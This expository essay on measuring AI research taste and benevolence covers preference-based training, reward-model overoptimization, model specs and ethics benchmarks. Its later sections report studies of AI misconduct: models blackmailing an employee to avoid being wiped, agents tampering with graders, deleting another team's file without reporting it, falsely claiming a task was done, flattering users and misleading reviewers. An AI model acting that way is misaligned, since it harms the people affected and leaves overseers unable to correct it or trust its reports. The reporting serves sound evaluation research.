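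The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have had about an even chance of doing that well. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of skill. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs, the model chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, much worse than guessing.

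Baig and colleagues' explanation is that the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question, though the researchers and the models had both been asked not to focus on that. When the question was removed, the models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. So part of the low score reflects a failure to follow the instruction rather than bad judgement about research.

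All the other models scored between about 40% and 60%, which is where a model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so progress in mathematics does not seem to have automatically improved this kind of judgement.

It is less clear that people are better at it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the researchers in *TASTE* had talked to one another before settling on their answers, while the models had not. A co-author conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers.

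### What a score means when experts disagree

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which makes q about 0.87. A model that was always right would agree with the experts' choices only 87% of the time, and the test would count its best insights as mistakes. If the experts share a fashionable error, the perfect model would score lower still.

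However, there may not always be a right answer. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading could remove most of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Experiments could settle these. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease. In these cases, two well-informed people can rank the same proposals in opposite orders without either making a mistake, as Model X and Model Y did with systems A and B.

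Some researchers measure results instead of relying on experts' opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate AI system carries out. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts, although the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The growth rate also depends on the measure used. By computing power saved, the leading models' taste has doubled every three months since December 2025, but by final scores, it doubles only about every 15 months.

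Sherburn's test leaves out the choice of problem, which is harder to score. *TastyBench* tries to measure it by asking models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, but citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the work of AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions, so "better taste" is ambiguous in much the same way as "smarter".

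Even a test of results is hard to imagine for a life problem. We could follow many 15-year-olds who marry and many who wait, and learn which group is happier at 40. That would improve an adviser's factual knowledge, but we still wouldn't know how this girl's life would have gone if she had taken the other advice, or how much weight to give her happiness at 16.

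## Benevolence as a training target for AI

Companies that train language models try to make them kinder, more honest and less harmful without an exact definition of any of these words. Raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, without having to explain what "better" means. Developers then train the model to give more answers like the chosen ones.

### A score learned from choices

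In 1927 Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who later proposed seven primary mental abilities, asked students which of two crimes was more serious. From many such choices he worked out a scale of seriousness for nineteen offences. His formula used the bell curve. Most AI developers use a simpler one, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

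1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

This is Rasch's model with a rival answer in place of the test question.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write an angry email to his sister. Answer A offers a calmer draft and suggests waiting until morning, answer B writes the email, and answer C writes it and adds insults. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. If 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1, so B's score is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. Only the differences matter, so we can set C's score at 0, which puts B at 1.39 and A at 2.48. The formula then predicts odds of 12 to 1 for A against C, or about 92%. If raters who compare A with C directly choose A only 60% of the time, a single score for each answer doesn't describe their judgements.

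Nobody can collect ratings for every possible answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Researchers had earlier used a similar method to teach a robot to do backflips, showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which looked best. The writer Brian Christian hopes that the same method will work for "kindness". Melanie Mitchell replies in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that kindness depends much more on context than a backflip does. For example, we want an assistant to be truthful, but also to protect other people's privacy and avoid insulting them.

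Raters also agree more about backflips than about answers. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%. The formula treats all disagreement alike. Suppose 60% of raters firmly prefer a painful truth and 40% firmly prefer a comforting answer. The painful truth scores 0.41 higher, as it would if every rater were nearly indifferent and they still split 60 to 40. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will then tell everyone the painful truth, including people who firmly prefer comfort. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, criticises OpenAI for reporting InstructGPT's success as a single "win rate", which hides such divisions.

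### Training too hard on the score

A reward model is a proxy for raters' judgements, which are a proxy for what is good for people, so Goodhart's law applies twice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the gap between reward models and the judgements they are trained to predict. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a request, picked the one that a small model scored highest, and scored that answer with the large model.

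As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The large model's score fitted the curve

gain = d × (α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones, α is how useful the small model is at first, and β is how quickly it goes wrong. The table shows the curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

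| Answers to choose from | Gain by the large model's score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

With these values, choosing the best of a million answers gives a worse result than choosing the best of four. Larger reward models slowed the decline, and reinforcement learning, the usual training method, produced a similarly shaped curve. A developer could stop at the peak, but finding it requires the judgements that the reward model was supposed to replace.

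Later evidence concerns the second gap, between what people approve and what is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human preferences made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

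The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered people. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its standard tests and a trial with users had both looked good, but they missed the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, without explaining why, and OpenAI overruled them.

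### Written principles

Developers also write down what they want. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They acknowledged that these criteria are partly subjective and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for interpreting them. The criteria can also conflict, for example when someone asks how to make explosives. Anthropic later reported one combined score for all three. Johnson criticises both this score and the win rate.

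In 2022 Anthropic replaced some of its human raters with a model that compared two answers using a principle from a written list, which Anthropic called a constitution. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, and favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic writes there that it generally uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their normal sense. Unlike Carnap's explication, this approach keeps the vague word and relies on the model to have learned its ordinary use from human writing, so it avoids Strawson's complaint about changing the subject. But people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about whether the model has followed the constitution.

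OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Model Spec* (2025) consisted mainly of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for deciding which instructions take priority. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values. The table gives their meanings as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| Value | Meaning |
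|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respecting firm limits and considering foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act |
| Care | Attending to everyone affected, following social norms and doing reliable work |

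*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed the word "kindness" and a section called "Love humanity" in what it called deleting style guidance, since he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style. But OpenAI had never wanted a model that pursues the good of humanity on its own initiative. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which models should not pursue autonomously.

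Faithfulness to what people want resembles Dziewulski and Woźny's definition of altruism, under which a choice is judged by the recipient's own preferences, so it has the same problem when a gambling addict asks for a loan. Under the Model Spec's compromise, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency, but it may point out what the person could later regret, such as sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. This is sensible guidance, but two raters could still disagree about whether a particular warning was helpful or nagging.

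Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new rulebook, and it is testing new ways to teach them the rulebook's values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Whether good conduct carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how to teach values. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, and other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing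 someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, on a larger scale | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

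Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations close to the test made little difference until the examples included reasons. Training on examples of advice to people facing dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas closer to the test, even though a person, never the AI, had to decide what to do in the advice examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

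They also tried keeping only the examples that Anthropic's reward model scored highly, but this worked even less well than the simple examples of good behaviour. The reward model's scores were unreliable for situations unlike the ordinary conversations it was trained on.

A low rate of blackmail matters less if the model has only learned to pass blackmail tests, so Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, but training on the advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, and its rate was almost the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. But in situations very different from the test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

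In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this text was designed around blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorised it. Yet the models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "What do you think?"

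Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the fictional dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that it is safe in untested situations. They experimented mainly on Claude's Sonnet and Haiku models, and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

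### Counting how often agents cheat

Cheating is one of the few kinds of bad conduct that people can count. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test that gives AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, opportunities to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes several forms of cheating, such as tampering with the program that marks the agent's work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

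The figures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates form a ratio scale, so we can say that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The order of the top two is less certain, because even with 1,000 runs each, they would have cheated 8 and 11 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average also gives every scenario the same weight, so deleting another team's file may count no more than taking a harmless shortcut. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

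When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). So neither organisation found a model that never cheats. To meet the requirement of agreement, they would also have to rank the same models in the same order.

It is harder to tell whether the rates predict behaviour elsewhere. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models,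 and found that cheating depends heavily on what other agents do.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with no earlier work to look at | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing no earlier work | 32% |

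In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat often in a team. It might still cheat less than its rivals in a team, but a buyer can't use a test of single agents to predict how much it will cheat there.

Cheating may also signal worse problems. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that in an Anthropic study from August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But a model that rarely cheats can still have other faults. Gray Swan scores flattery and manipulative tricks separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rates were 17.0% and 30.7%. If one model cheats less and another flatters less, a buyer has to decide which fault matters more. An agent that never cheats may still be unkind, since it may do exactly what a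 cruel employer asks.

### Why goals are harder to score than predictions

Some writers think benevolence will always be harder to measure than intelligence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a goal. Predictions can be scored objectively, because there is only one world to check them against.

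A poorly chosen scoring rule can reward false certainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and we award points equal to the probability they gave to what actually happens. An honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 0.8. If we instead award the natural logarithm of the probability, an honest forecast earns −0.50 on average and a forecast of 99% earns −0.93. Another advantage of the logarithm is that the total score is the same whether we ask about rain and wind together or separately. For example, if the forecaster gives wind a 50% chance whether or not it rains, and both occur, the score is ln(0.8 × 0.5) = ln 0.8 + ln 0.5.

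According to the supplement, as two systems with the same information get better at predicting, their forecasts become more alike, but their goals don't tend to converge in this way. If Alice loves pineapple on pizza and Bob hates it, both can be excellent at getting the pizza they want, and neither is making a mistake. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone who chooses consistently under uncertainty acts as if they had a set of probabilities and a utility function. We can check the probabilities against the world, but the theorem allows any utility function. More computing power may therefore correct a false prediction, but it won't by itself correct a bad goal.

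Mitchell doubts that goals and intelligence can be neatly separated, because in people they are closely connected. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. Even if she is right, the machine might not be kind, since intelligent people with a normal upbringing can be cruel.

The two kinds of score also differ less than they seem to. We can score each forecast objectively, but we need weights, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, to decide whether someone who is better at forecasting the weather is a better forecaster overall than someone who is better at forecasting elections. And what people consider kind is a fact about the world, which a system can predict more or less accurately. A reward model makes such predictions, and we can check them against the raters' choices. As models improve, they should get better at predicting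 which answer most people would call kinder.

An AI system may know what would be kind without acting on that knowledge, just as a swindler can. The difficulty for engineers is therefore mainly in testing. A system that predicts well on a test has shown that it can predict, but one that behaves kindly may be kind or may have learned what testers like to see. In either case it would get the same good score, but its behaviour could be very different when nobody is testing.

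### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Alexandra Sasha Luccioni object to the idea of a test for ethical AI. They argue that a benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system's answers with, and that ethics has no agreed set of correct answers. People can agree on whether a picture shows a cat, for example, but philosophers still disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five.

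Asking the public doesn't solve this problem. The Moral Machine website asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Their answers show what people prefer, but if the majority is wrong, a car that always follows it would be popular rather than ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", which prompts people to ask whose values a system follows.

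LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a score on such a test doesn't prove that a system is ethical. But a developer who wants to compare two systems can leave out the hardest dilemmas. Almost everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't delete a colleague's file and hide the deletion, whatever they think about sacrificing one person to save five. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept Gray Swan's test as a measure of that widely shared value. Their objection would still apply to anyone who calls the higher-scoring system "more ethical" without saying by which values.

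Johnson proposes describing a model's values without marking them right or wrong. Her World Values Benchmark compares a model's answers with those of people in many countries who took the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested answered most like respondents in Russia and Vietnam and least like those in the Netherlands. This comparison is informative, but an engineer who wants a kinder model still has to decide which country's answers to aim for, if any. A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Google's PaLM model, for example, gave different answers depending on whether she asked how important or how unimportant religion was in its life.

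Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), think the main task is to find out why a model gives a good answer. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant facts. A model may give a good answer only because it is repeating something from its training text. One way to check is to change the details of a case. If a model advises a nurse to tell a patient about a mistake, its advice shouldn't change when we change the nurse's name, but perhaps it should if the patient has asked not to hear bad news. This test requires people to agree only about which details matter, which is often easier than agreeing about the answer. Haas and colleagues also accept that good answers may differ between cultures, so a competent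 model might have to recognise several acceptable ones.

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues applied a related idea in *MoReBench* (2025), which grades models' reasoning about 1,000 moral cases. Experts listed more than 23,000 points that good reasoning should include or avoid, such as noticing who else a decision would affect. Experts who disagree about what to do can often agree on such a list. Models' scores in mathematics and programming didn't predict their scores on these cases, which is some evidence that skill at ethical reasoning doesn't come automatically with other skills. But the lists resemble the criteria of the Berlin wisdom test, and a model could learn to mention everyone affected by a decision without giving their interests any weight when it acts.
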